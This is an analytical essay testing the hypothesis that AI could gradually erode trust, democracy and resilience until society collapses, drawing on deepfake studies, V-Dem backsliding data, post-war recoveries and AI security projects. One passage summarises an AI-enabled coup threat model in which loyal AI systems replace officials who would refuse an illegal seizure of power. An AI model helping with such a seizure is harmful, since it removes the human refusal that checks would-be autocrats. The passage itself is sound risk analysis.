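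In experiments, dismissing true reports as fake helped politicians less than one might fear. In a study of more than 15,000 American adults published in 2025, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians kept more support by calling true reports of a scandal misinformation. This worked for written reports, but not for those that included a video. The study predates the best current video generators, so video may have become easier to deny.

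Training can also help people recognise fakes without making them doubt everything. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images. However, better generators could make any particular lesson obsolete.

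All of this evidence is about trust in media, and someone who stops believing videos may still trust her neighbours. Much of it also comes from rich, stable countries. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, notes that few researchers have examined public reactions in fragile states, where trust in institutions is already low. These states may be the closest to a threshold, if one exists.

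### What the 2026 models assume

Several models published in 2026 describe how AI could undermine trust or knowledge, and some describe the result as collapse. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models public trust in government AI and the intensity of controversy about it. Controversy lowers trust and leads to more controversy. In the paper's standard case, about 90 percent of a controversy carries over from one step to the next, so half of its effect is gone in less than seven steps. At 99 percent, the same decline takes 69 steps. Above roughly 100 percent, any disturbance grows without limit.

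That boundary is a threshold in how controversy spreads, but no scandal can push the modelled society from one stable state into another, because the model has only one equilibrium. Lai and colleagues write that their model does not represent "irreversible tipping between governance regimes", that its linear equations leave out hysteresis, and that they have not calibrated it with data. They also conclude that a society with high trust can be fragile and one with low trust stable. This follows from the linear equations, in which the level of trust cannot affect whether the system recovers. If distrust makes real controversies harder to settle, the conclusion may be wrong.

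Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, claim to find an actual tipping point. They connect human thinking ability, H, with the quality of available data and the capability of AI models trained on it. If u is the share of thinking that people leave to AI, and there is no outside support such as education, then

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH

where a and b are positive constants. They say that above a critical u, the healthy state loses its stability and the system moves to a degenerate one. But for any fixed u above zero, their full set of equations is linear and has exactly one steady state, which is always stable. With a = b = 1, H settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 4 when people leave 20 percent of their thinking to AI, 1 at 50 percent and 0.25 at 80 percent. That is a severe decline, but it has no jump and reverses if people rely on AI less.

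Wu and colleagues take the critical value from a simulation, placing it where data quality falls most steeply. Almost any declining curve has a steepest part, so finding one is not evidence of a tipping point. The decline also follows from the equation's assumption that relying on AI erodes thinking ability. Wu and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and do not claim to have validated it.

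Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, describe a model in which AI can reduce welfare without a tipping point. People work in pairs and share the benefits, and each can do the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. The model assumes that AI gets worse as more people use it, because it increasingly trains on its own output. In one example, everyone would do the work if AI didn't exist, and welfare would be 2.5. With AI, half of the people switch to it and welfare settles at 2.25, which leaves everyone worse off even though each person is choosing sensibly. If AI's quality did not decline with use, welfare would rise to 3. The model always has exactly one stable state, so the loss would not persist if the conditions that caused it were reversed.

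*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a tipping point in shared knowledge. In the model, people who study a problem for themselves also add a little to a stock of general knowledge that everyone can use. If AI gives good enough personal advice, they may stop making the effort, and the stock shrinks until it vanishes. The collapse happens only if AI's accuracy exceeds a threshold and people's effort responds strongly enough to that accuracy.

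*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge itself. That assumption looks increasingly doubtful, since AI systems now contribute to mathematical research. The paper also cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on the programming site Stack Overflow. The decline fits the first part of the mechanism but doesn't show that shared knowledge will fall to zero.

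In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that everyone in the model has the same preferences and that the generations don't overlap. She argues that adding older people who pass on what they know would change the model's conclusions about stability. She is probably right that these assumptions matter, since differences between people were enough to remove the threshold in the trust game, and some people enjoy finding things out even when a machine could tell them. But a more realistic model might still have a tipping point if the differences were too small to remove it.

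A summary by the MIT Stone Center proposes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, to rebuild public knowledge above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on AI's accuracy. The case for the moratorium depends heavily on that tipping point existing. If knowledge instead declines smoothly and recovers when people make more effort, a cap or tax alone might be enough. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better ways to share and pool human knowledge always raise welfare, so improving them is the safer policy while the existence of a tipping point remains uncertain.

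## Whether democracies erode gradually or break suddenly

Researchers have measured democracy far more thoroughly than social trust. V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, has yearly ratings for 202 countries and territories, some going back to 1789. These ratings are one of the best places to check whether institutions tend to weaken slowly and then collapse at a threshold.

### From coups to elected leaders

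For much of the twentieth century, democracies typically ended in military coups. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued that coups and blatant election fraud had become rarer. Elected leaders now more often weaken the institutions that could stop them, for instance by filling courts with allies or harassing newspapers. This weakening of democratic institutions by those who hold office is called *democratic backsliding*. A policy brief from V-Dem, citing work by Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg, describes it as a gradual process behind a legal façade.

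V-Dem uses a broader term, autocratization, for any substantial decline in democracy, including one that begins in a dictatorship. It asks experts to judge, for example, whether courts are independent, and combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections and the freedoms they depend on. The Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties and the power of courts and parliaments to restrain the government. A decline counts as autocratization once yearly falls of more than 0.01 in the electoral index add up to more than 0.1.

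By this measure, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The 44 countries contain 41 percent of the world's people. Only 18 countries were becoming more democratic. The report counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but so many countries lie near the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

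Sudden breaks still happen, as when soldiers seized power in Burkina Faso in 2022 and in Niger in 2023. Elected governments can also erode democracy quickly. V-Dem's liberal index for the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. A decline of that size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India. The American fall in 2025 alone was 0.18. V-Dem has recorded only six larger one-year falls anywhere since 2000, and five of those followed military coups.

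### Whether the experts have become harsher

These figures rest on expert opinion, and Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, doubt that it is reliable enough to show a worldwide decline. They looked instead at facts that can be recorded with little judgement. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, whereas they should lose less often if leaders everywhere were entrenching themselves. Winners' share of the vote has, if anything, fallen, and leaders evade term limits no more often than before. The evidence on the press was mixed, since governments jailed more journalists but fewer died because of their work.

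Little and Meng suspect that experts have become more pessimistic after years of news about backsliding. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are stricter than others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. The average country's liberal index peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by 10 percent. If experts now rated the same conditions 0.04 lower, that would account for the whole decline.

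V-Dem researchers replied that election results are too narrow a measure of democracy and that they found little evidence of experts becoming harsher. The first point is convincing, because a government can censor the press and still lose an election during a recession. Little and Meng accept that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that their indicators miss, but they want better evidence that this has happened. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) takes a middle position. It uses observable facts to predict experts' scores and finds that backsliding began later and has been milder than some indices suggest.

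Some of the disagreement comes from different ways of averaging. Little and Meng count every country equally, while V-Dem's headline figures count every person equally. Suppose nine small countries keep their scores, and a tenth, with as many people as the other nine together, loses 0.3. The average country's score falls by 0.03, but the average person's falls by 0.15. In V-Dem's data, the average person's score has fallen 30 percent since 2003, largely because populous countries such as India have declined. Little and Meng's election data also end in 2020.

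The accumulative hypothesis depends less on the world average than on what happens inside a country once its institutions weaken. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, write that everyone in the debate agrees that backsliding is occurring in at least some countries. To study a single country, researchers can also use records of individual events, such as arrests and protests. The research group Democratic Erosion (2025) considers these records good for showing how erosion and resistance happen in practice, but harder to compare between countries.

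### The income above which democracies survived

The best-known candidate for a threshold is national income. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), Adam Przeworski and colleagues used data from 1950 to 1990 to estimate how long democracies would last on average at different levels of income per person. The yearly risks below follow from their estimates.

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Expected life of a democracy | Yearly risk of failure |
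|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 8.5 years | 12% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 16 years | 6% |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 33 years | 3% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 100 years | 1% |
| Above about 6,000 | no failures | none observed |

Przeworski and Fernando Limongi later put the exact figure at 6,055 dollars, Argentina's income shortly before its 1976 coup. Above that level, 32 democracies had lasted a combined 736 years, and none had failed.

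The table shows a risk that shrinks steadily as income rises, rather than one that drops at a threshold. The figure of 6,055 dollars is the highest income at which a democracy had failed so far, and nothing need change at that exact point. With a yearly risk of 0.4 percent, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures in 736 years. The finding does suggest that rich countries have a large margin of safety, at least against the coups that ended most democracies in that period.

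Whether wealth also protects democracies against elected leaders depends on the definition of democracy. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018, when it was far richer than Argentina had been. Przeworski, however, defined democracy as a system in which ruling parties lose elections, and Hungary's ruling party lost one in April 2026.

### Whether backsliding has a point of no return

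*How democracies prevail* (2021) distinguishes a democracy's ability to avoid a substantial decline from its ability to avoid breakdown once a decline has begun. V-Dem's record suggests that democracies are fairly good at avoiding decline but bad at avoiding breakdown once it starts. More than half have had no substantial decline since 1994. But of the 49 declines since then with a known outcome, 41 (84 percent) ended in breakdown, according to the V-Dem brief.

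The real risk is lower. Another 15 declines were still under way, and if all of those democracies survived, the rate would drop to 64 percent. V-Dem also leaves out declines of 0.1 or less, so its figures exclude would-be autocrats who lost office early. Most importantly, "breakdown" means crossing the line that V-Dem draws between democracy and autocracy. A country that declines steadily will cross that line if it declines far enough, even if nothing special happens there.

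*How democracies prevail* also finds that democratic resilience has become substantially weaker since the end of the Cold War. This could be the slow loss that Kasirzadeh describes, but average resilience could also have fallen without any individual democracy becoming weaker. The number of democracies grew from 36 in 1975 to 95 in 2016, and many of the new ones were poor or had little experience of free elections.

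In *Stability of democracies* (2019), Karoline Wiesner and colleagues apply complex systems theory to the question and argue that a democracy's stability depends on norms and expectations as well as laws. Expectations could well produce a threshold. An official may refuse an illegal order if she thinks her colleagues will refuse too, but obey if she thinks she will be alone, so a small loss of confidence could turn widespread refusal into widespread obedience. Wiesner and colleagues explain how one might study such effects but do not measure a threshold in any democracy.

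### How often democracies recover

Democratic breakdown is often temporary. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) studies what V-Dem now calls U-turns, in which a recovery closely follows a decline. Since 1994, democracy has returned in this way after 54 percent of breakdowns. Successful recoveries usually began within one electoral cycle. As of the V-Dem brief of January 2025, no democracy had returned to its former level after declining for more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

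V-Dem concludes that autocratic rule becomes entrenched with time. That is plausible, since a leader who stays for ten years can appoint most of the judges. But the recovery rate could also fall over time without any entrenchment. Suppose half of backsliding countries have a 30 percent chance of recovering each year, and the other half have a 2 percent chance. At first, 16 percent recover per year. After ten years, nearly all of the first half have recovered, and the rate among the remaining countries is 3 percent, although no country's chances have changed.

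Others doubt that the recoveries last. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, looked at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, about four fifths of them kept their regained level of democracy for at least five years. Of roughly 20 cases since then, only Mali and Malawi did, and both had ceased to be democracies by the sixth year. Some recent recoveries were less than five years old, so the record may look worse than it is if the count treats them as failures. But Zambia's recovery did not last. Its voters removed an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021, and V-Dem restored its status as a democracy in 2022, then withdrew it in 2025 after new attacks on the media and other freedoms.

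Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why gains fade. Loyalists of the old government remain in courts and agencies. The new leaders find it convenient to keep the powers they inherited. Conditions at home and abroad have also become less favourable, with more polarization and foreign propaganda. They warn that each authoritarian episode may make a full recovery less likely, which would be an example of Kasirzadeh's second premise within a single country, but they do not test this by comparing first episodes with later ones.

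### Poland, South Korea and Hungary

**Poland** is an example of hysteresis, because reversing the damage to its institutions requires more political power than causing it did. After the Law and Justice party won power in 2015, it replaced judges on the Constitutional Tribunal and took control of public broadcasting within about a year. This took only a parliamentary majority and an allied president. Donald Tusk's coalition won the 2023 election and also has a majority, but President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, resisted its reform of the Tribunal. Karol Nawrocki, whom the party also supported, succeeded Duda in 2025. Overriding a presidential veto takes three fifths of the votes in the lower house, which the coalition does not have. V-Dem's rating for Poland has risen by 0.23 since 2022 but remains below its 2015 level.

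**South Korea** faced a much more sudden threat. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in and voted within hours to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, voters elected an opposition president in June, and a court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026. South Korea's democracy survived this severe shock even though it was already weakened, with V-Dem recording a decline up to 2023. V-Dem rated the country a liberal democracy at the end of 2025.

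Hungary's liberal index had fallen by 0.45 since 2009, the largest fall on V-Dem's list for 2025. Orbán's party, Fidesz, rewrote the constitution and the electoral rules and brought much of the press under friendly ownership. Yet in April 2026, after 16 years in power, Orbán lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Tisza won more than two thirds of the seats, a majority enlarged by the same election rules that had enlarged Fidesz's.

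A change of government only begins a recovery, as Poland and Zambia show. But Magyar's majority is large enough to amend the constitution, an advantage Tusk has never had. If Hungary returns to its old rating, it will be a clear exception to V-Dem's ten-year pattern. Hungary's election also gives some support to Little and Meng's view that election results contain information expert ratings can miss.

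### Decline and reversal, with some sudden breaks

When elected leaders weaken a democracy, the record fits decline and reversal better than decline followed by a sudden break. The decline typically takes years, and the resulting regime is often less stable than the word "breakdown" suggests. Coups, by contrast, can destroy a democracy overnight. But a coup doesn't prove that a slow loss of resilience came first, and South Korea shows that such a loss doesn't guarantee collapse.

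Individual institutions could still have thresholds that a national index doesn't show. Control of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal changed within about a year, and the tribunal then resisted reform for far longer, while the country's overall rating changed more slowly. The thresholds in the accumulative hypothesis are therefore more likely to exist in a court or an electoral commission than in "democracy" as a whole.

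Even lasting backsliding falls far short of the catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes, which is the unrecoverable collapse of society. Citizens of autocracies such as Russia lose freedoms, possibly for a long time, but their governments still collect taxes and run hospitals.

### What AI has demonstrably changed

The timing makes it unlikely that recent AI caused the global pattern. V-Dem's count of autocratizing countries peaked at 50 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, and was down to 44 in 2025. Some of the drop does not reflect recovery, since Russia and Türkiye left the list after their declines had ended in stable autocracy. The most common tactics in 2025, media censorship and repression of civil society, also long predate AI.

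The evidence on elections is mostly of attempts to influence them. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost to Robert Fico's, and V-Dem has since recorded a substantial decline in democracy under Fico's government. Fico's party won by about five percentage points, and nobody has shown that the recording swayed enough voters to decide the election. If it did, AI helped start a case of backsliding. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive.

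Chatbots may prove more influential than fake recordings. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. This is direct evidence that AI can change political opinions, but the participants had agreed to talk about politics, whereas a real campaign would first have to persuade people to talk to its chatbot.

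The evidence for an effect on surveillance is stronger. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared protests across China with police purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local unrest led to more purchases, and places that had bought more then had less unrest under conditions that would normally produce it. The researchers used changes in the weather, which affect whether people protest, to separate cause from effect. The study is evidence that AI makes an existing autocracy more resilient, but it does not show that AI weakens democracies.

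There are only scattered examples of AI's role in executive power. In 2025 ProPublica reported that staff of DOGE, the office President Trump set up to cut federal spending, had used AI to mark more than 2,000 veterans' affairs contracts for possible cancellation, sometimes after the AI misread their value. AI may have made such cuts faster. But the largest American decline in V-Dem's data was in Congress's checks on the president, and Nord and colleagues attribute it to Congress ceding its powers, which required no AI.

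### What AI might change, by analogy

The more serious concern is that AI could replace the people who can stop a leader by refusing to cooperate. In Seoul, some soldiers moved slowly and avoided force, while parliamentary staff barricaded the doors. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a leader with loyal AI systems would need far fewer human helpers. Kulveit and colleagues worry similarly about states that no longer depend on their citizens.

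Suppose a seizure of power depends on 1,000 officials and fails if more than 300 refuse to cooperate. If 400 would refuse, it fails. If AI replaces half of the officials, chosen at random, only about 200 who would refuse remain, and the attempt succeeds, although nobody has become less loyal to the constitution. V-Dem's ratings might show no decline beforehand, because the courts, newspapers and elections would be working as before. No government has yet automated its army or civil service to anything like this degree, so the danger is an inference from how past attempts failed. Governments could reduce the danger in advance, for example by requiring human approval for the use of force against civilians.

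## Whether modern societies recover from severe shocks

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis ends in irreversible collapse, whereas democratic backsliding leaves a working state behind. Her fourth and fifth premises are that beyond some threshold a modest shock has disproportionate effects, and that society then does not recover. Critics can object that industrial societies have lived through two world wars, pandemics and the destruction of whole cities without such a collapse.

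### Japan and West Germany after 1945

The best-measured recovery is that of Japan's cities after the Second World War. Allied bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 cities and killed about 300,000 people. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Davis and Weinstein used census data on 303 cities to test whether the bombing permanently reduced cities' shares of the national population. After allowing for prewar growth, they estimated that the bombed cities had regained 76 percent of their lost share by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

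Government reconstruction money explains little of this recovery. It accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in the worst-hit cities, which grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960. Many of the new residents were returning refugees. But Hiroshima, where the bomb had killed at least a fifth of the people, also returned to its earlier trend. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2008) found no support for the idea that bombing had moved cities into a different stable state.

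These results concern each city's share of the total, so they would look the same if all of Japan had stayed poor. In fact, Japan's output per person passed its pre-war level in the mid-1950s.

West Germany's shock was closer to the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario, which begins with an attack on power grids. From mid-1944, Allied bombers concentrated on power stations, fuel plants and railways. Coal no longer reached the factories, and output fell by about two thirds within a year, according to *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008). Shortages continued after the war. Econlib reports that food production per person in 1947 was 51 percent of its 1938 level, and the official ration sometimes fell to 1,040 calories a day.

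Most of West Germany's factories survived the Second World War. In 1948, the country had 13 percent more industrial capacity than in 1936, but total output was only 64 percent of its 1938 level. The economy then grew by nearly 8 percent a year in the 1950s and returned to the path it had been on before 1914. *The bombing of Germany* (Vonyó, 2012) shows that housing was one constraint on the recovery, because urban industry lacked workers until the cities had rebuilt their homes.

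Eichengreen and Ritschl also credit the recovery to the stability of German economic institutions. Much of the regulation of the 1930s, including an expanded system of vocational training, still existed in 1945, and West Germany quickly reinstated the collective bargaining of the Weimar Republic. The case is therefore limited evidence about the accumulative hypothesis, because Kasirzadeh fears that AI will wear down institutions, while the bombing destroyed buildings and railways but left much of the institutional framework in place.

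### Recoveries that might not have happened

A system can have two stable states and still recover from a particular shock. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024) conclude in *The economic dynamics of city structure* that Hiroshima did so. The bomb destroyed nearly every building within two kilometres of the centre, yet within five years the centre was again the city's main hub. In their model, people want to live and work where others do, so moving back makes sense only if they expect others to do the same. The model therefore has another equilibrium, in which the centre stays empty. They suggest that rebuilding plans, surviving property rights and the tram network may have led people to expect a recovery, and so to move back.

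The German evidence also suggests that recovery is not automatic. *Looking for Multiple Equilibria when Geography Matters* (Bosker, Brakman and colleagues, 2005) found support for two stable states in the growth of German cities. *The strategic bombing of German cities during World War II* (Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, 2004) found that the effect of the bombing faded in West Germany but not in East Germany. An earlier version of the 2004 paper names the two countries' different economic systems as the most likely reason.

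If expectations matter this much, a society that had lost trust might fail to rebuild even if it kept its factories and skills. Kasirzadeh could use this mechanism to connect her second premise, that harms outpace repair, with her fifth. She would still have to show that AI damages this kind of expectation and that people could not restore it with a credible plan.

### How people behave when systems fail

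The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 struck worldwide and killed far more people than the bombing of Japan. Robert Barro and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it killed about 40 million people, or 2 percent of the world's population, and cut output per person by about 6 percent in a typical country. Governments and economies kept functioning, even though many countries had just fought a world war.

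Research on disasters helps explain why. The sociologists who started the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963 found that panic is rare and that survivors usually do much of the early rescue work. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, by contrast, blackouts quickly lead to riots.

New York's blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were mostly calm, but during the blackout of July 1977 people looted or damaged more than 1,600 shops and set over 1,000 fires in a single night. The city had nearly gone bankrupt two years earlier, and unemployment was high. This fits the claim that a weakened society reacts worse to the same kind of shock, although the 1977 blackout also began at night during a heatwave, when most shops had closed. The damage did not lead to a wider collapse, and the calm in 2003 suggests that the city had recovered whatever resilience it had lost by 1977.

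### Losses that last

Economies often survive a crisis without making up what they lost. In *Growth Dynamics* (2008), Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena studied 190 countries and found that output usually stayed well below its earlier trend after a financial crisis. Ten years after the crisis, a typical country had regained less than one percentage point of its deepest loss. After civil wars, output partially rebounded.

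Suppose an economy that grows by 2 percent a year loses 7.5 percent of its output in a banking crisis and then resumes its former growth. It passes its old level after four years but stays 7.5 percent below its old trend forever. Its engineering resilience relative to that trend is therefore zero, but the loss does not push it towards collapse. Even if such a crisis struck every 20 years, average growth would fall only from 2 percent to about 1.6 percent.

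Laurence Ball estimated that by 2015 the productive capacity of 23 rich countries was on average 8.4 percent below the path it was on before the 2008 crisis. Greece did much worse. Its output fell by about a quarter and more than a quarter of its workers lost their jobs, but it kept holding free elections and changing governments.

Financial crises spread into politics. Manuel Funke and colleagues studied more than 800 elections in 20 countries since 1870 and found that far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30 percent after financial crises, for example from 10 to 13 percent. Ordinary recessions had no such effect. This is some of the better evidence for Kasirzadeh's third premise, that weakness in one subsystem makes others more vulnerable. But most of the political effect faded within ten years.

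Losses in education may last longer. In 2023, Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35 percent of a school year's learning during the COVID-19 pandemic. They fell behind early in the pandemic and had not caught up by 2022. Adults rarely go back to school to make up lost learning, so the loss could last through these pupils' working lives. For years, it would barely affect a national average of adult skills.

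### When states break down

Some modern states have collapsed, and in several cases the immediate trigger was small. In Lebanon, a proposed tax of up to six dollars a month on WhatsApp calls set off mass protests in October 2019. The banks closed for two weeks and then restricted withdrawals, because the financial system had long depended on new deposits to pay its existing debts. The currency eventually lost about 98 percent of its value. In Syria, the arrest of schoolboys for anti-government graffiti in 2011 led to protests, and the government's violent response led to civil war.

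These are the closest real examples of a modest shock with disproportionate effects. They are easy to overrate in hindsight, because governments everywhere announce unpopular taxes and arrest teenagers, and this rarely has such effects. But Lebanon had a slow variable as well as a trigger, since its banks' hidden losses had been growing for years.

What failed, and what survived, differed widely:

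- **Soviet Union.** The central government disappeared in 1991. Russia's output fell by roughly 40 percent by 1998, and male life expectancy dropped from about 64 to under 58 between 1990 and 1994. The governments of the 15 republics survived, however, and American money helped to secure the nuclear weapons.
- **Somalia.** No effective national government existed for about two decades after 1991. Clan elders settled disputes, and traders ran telephone and money-transfer companies, but a famine that began in 2010 killed about 260,000 people. Foreign troops delivered food in the 1990s without managing to rebuild the state, while Somaliland, in the north, built a fairly stable government largely by itself.
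- **Syria.** More than half of the people fled their homes, and the economy shrank by more than half. Russia and Iran kept the old government in power until December 2024, so outside help prolonged the war. But neighbouring countries took in millions of refugees, and about a million had returned by September 2025.
- **Lebanon.** The state could supply only a few hours of electricity a day. Families got by with private generators, solar panels and money from relatives abroad.

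All four societies survived and rebuilt some kind of order, though often with terrible suffering. Russia's output had returned to its Soviet level by about 2007. But the rest of the world was still functioning, and all four could turn to it for food, money or refuge.

### Pressure that does not let up

The most destructive attacks on Japan's cities took place within five months, and then they stopped. AI might do harm continuously. In the earlier model, if 10 percent of the damage is repaired each year, a single shock of 50 units shrinks to about 6 units after 20 years, whereas 5 units of new damage each year keep the total at 50.

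West German cities recovered from bombing, but Redding and Sturm (2008) found in *The Costs of Remoteness* that those close to the new border with East Germany went into relative decline after the country's division. The border cut them off from nearby markets, and that disadvantage continued for four decades. This is evidence that lasting pressure can cause a lasting decline even where a brief catastrophe did not. The decline was proportionate to the disadvantage, though, and the border cities did not collapse.

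Repeated disasters may also wear people out. A volunteer fire brigade, for example, may well have fewer volunteers after fighting three bad fires. Bales warns that frequent AI harms could cause disaster fatigue, in which defeatism and failing institutions keep a society from using the resources it has. He cites work from 2022 and 2023 by Valerie Ingham and colleagues on disaster fatigue in the Blue Mountains near Sydney, where bushfires, floods and COVID-19 struck in quick succession.

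Riris and colleagues found the opposite in past populations, which appeared to become hardier after repeated shocks. Perhaps the time between shocks determines which effect is stronger, since people need time to rest, rebuild and learn. Fatigue in a district also differs from fatigue in a country, because a district can get fresh help from elsewhere.

### Kasirzadeh's reply and the case of COVID-19

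Kasirzadeh answers the historical objection by pointing to how interconnected the modern world is. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread through an interconnected world. The World Health Organization estimates that it led to almost 15 million more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than would be expected in normal years. But the world economy shrank by only about 3 percent in 2020 and passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021. International ties also helped the recovery. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, a German company and an American one used it to develop a vaccine, and a British hospital gave the first dose outside a trial that December. Low-income countries waited much longer, and fewer than a tenth of their people had received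 a dose by the end of 2021.

COVID-19 was nevertheless a mild test in one way, because electricity, food supplies and the internet kept working. An attack that shut these down on several continents would remove the tools people used to cope with the pandemic. America was able to send coal to Europe after the war, but such an attack might leave no unaffected region able to send help. This is the best argument for Kasirzadeh's reply, and evidence from single countries cannot refute it.

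The global record is also short. If the world has been closely interconnected for 80 years without a collapse, an annual risk of up to about 3.7 percent is still consistent with that record at the 95 percent confidence level. Survivorship bias makes even this figure too low, because people can study the history of collapse only in a world where enough of them survived to do so. This bias matters much less for individual countries, because outsiders would survive to record their collapse.

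### Which premises lose support

Haydn Belfield's chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) considers both collapse and recovery. The historical record has different implications for each, and it counts most heavily against the fifth premise. Societies have rebuilt after losing almost half of the buildings in dozens of cities, two thirds of their output or their central government, so anyone who predicts permanent ruin needs to explain what would prevent rebuilding this time. A lack of outside help could make rebuilding slower and deadlier, but early states arose without such help, and survivors today would start with books, tools and scrap metal. Recovery might be impossible if the disaster also ruined the climate or left a durable tyranny in charge, but those are additional claims.

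The historical record weakens the fourth premise less, because large shocks that failed to topple sound societies show little about how small shocks affect weakened ones. Lebanon is a troubling example of a small shock to a weakened society. The evidence on the second premise is mixed, because some losses are permanent but economic growth has usually outpaced them. The historical cases cannot be used to test the first premise, because AI caused none of the shocks.

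The earlier calculation used a probability of 70 percent for each of the five premises, which put the whole chain at about 17 percent. Lowering only the fifth premise to 10 percent would reduce the chain to 2.4 percent. But the probability that the first four all hold would stay at 24 percent, and those four are enough for a catastrophe that humanity eventually recovers from.

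## AI as a source of resilience

Kasirzadeh's second premise, that harms outpace repair, concerns a net effect, so it could be false even if every harm Kasirzadeh describes is real. Suppose a society suffers 5 units of damage a year and repairs 10 percent of its outstanding damage each year, so damage settles at 50 units. If AI adds 2 units of damage a year but helps institutions repair 15 percent, damage settles at about 47 units (7 ÷ 0.15).

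In the model with two stable states, AI could help by improving outside conditions, for instance by stopping fraud before it reaches a bank. That moves society away from the threshold and lets it survive larger shocks. AI could also speed up recovery, which helps when shocks come in quick succession. Faster recovery does not move the tipping edge, however, so the largest single shock society can survive stays the same.

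Weakening the reinforcing feedback is riskier, because that feedback also sustains healthy institutions. In the earlier example, halving it made collapse milder but easier to trigger. A measure that interrupts only the downward spiral, such as correcting a false rumour before it starts a bank run, would avoid this drawback.

### Software flaws are easier to find than to fix

The most detailed evidence comes from computer security. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, AI systems built by seven teams searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

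Progress outside the contest was slower. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 software projects, including Linux and Android, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But Theori, the company that came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, is a much larger effort. It gave about 50 organisations early access to the model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

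Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, has benefited less so far. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. By late May it had reported 530 serious ones to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

The gap has since widened. By September, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but only about a tenth had reached its public ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 202 fixes in that ledger. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) puts the November figures at 217 fixes and 37,966 findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. The ledger probably misses some fixes, since Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 in September, but even that was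 less than 2 percent of the findings at the time.

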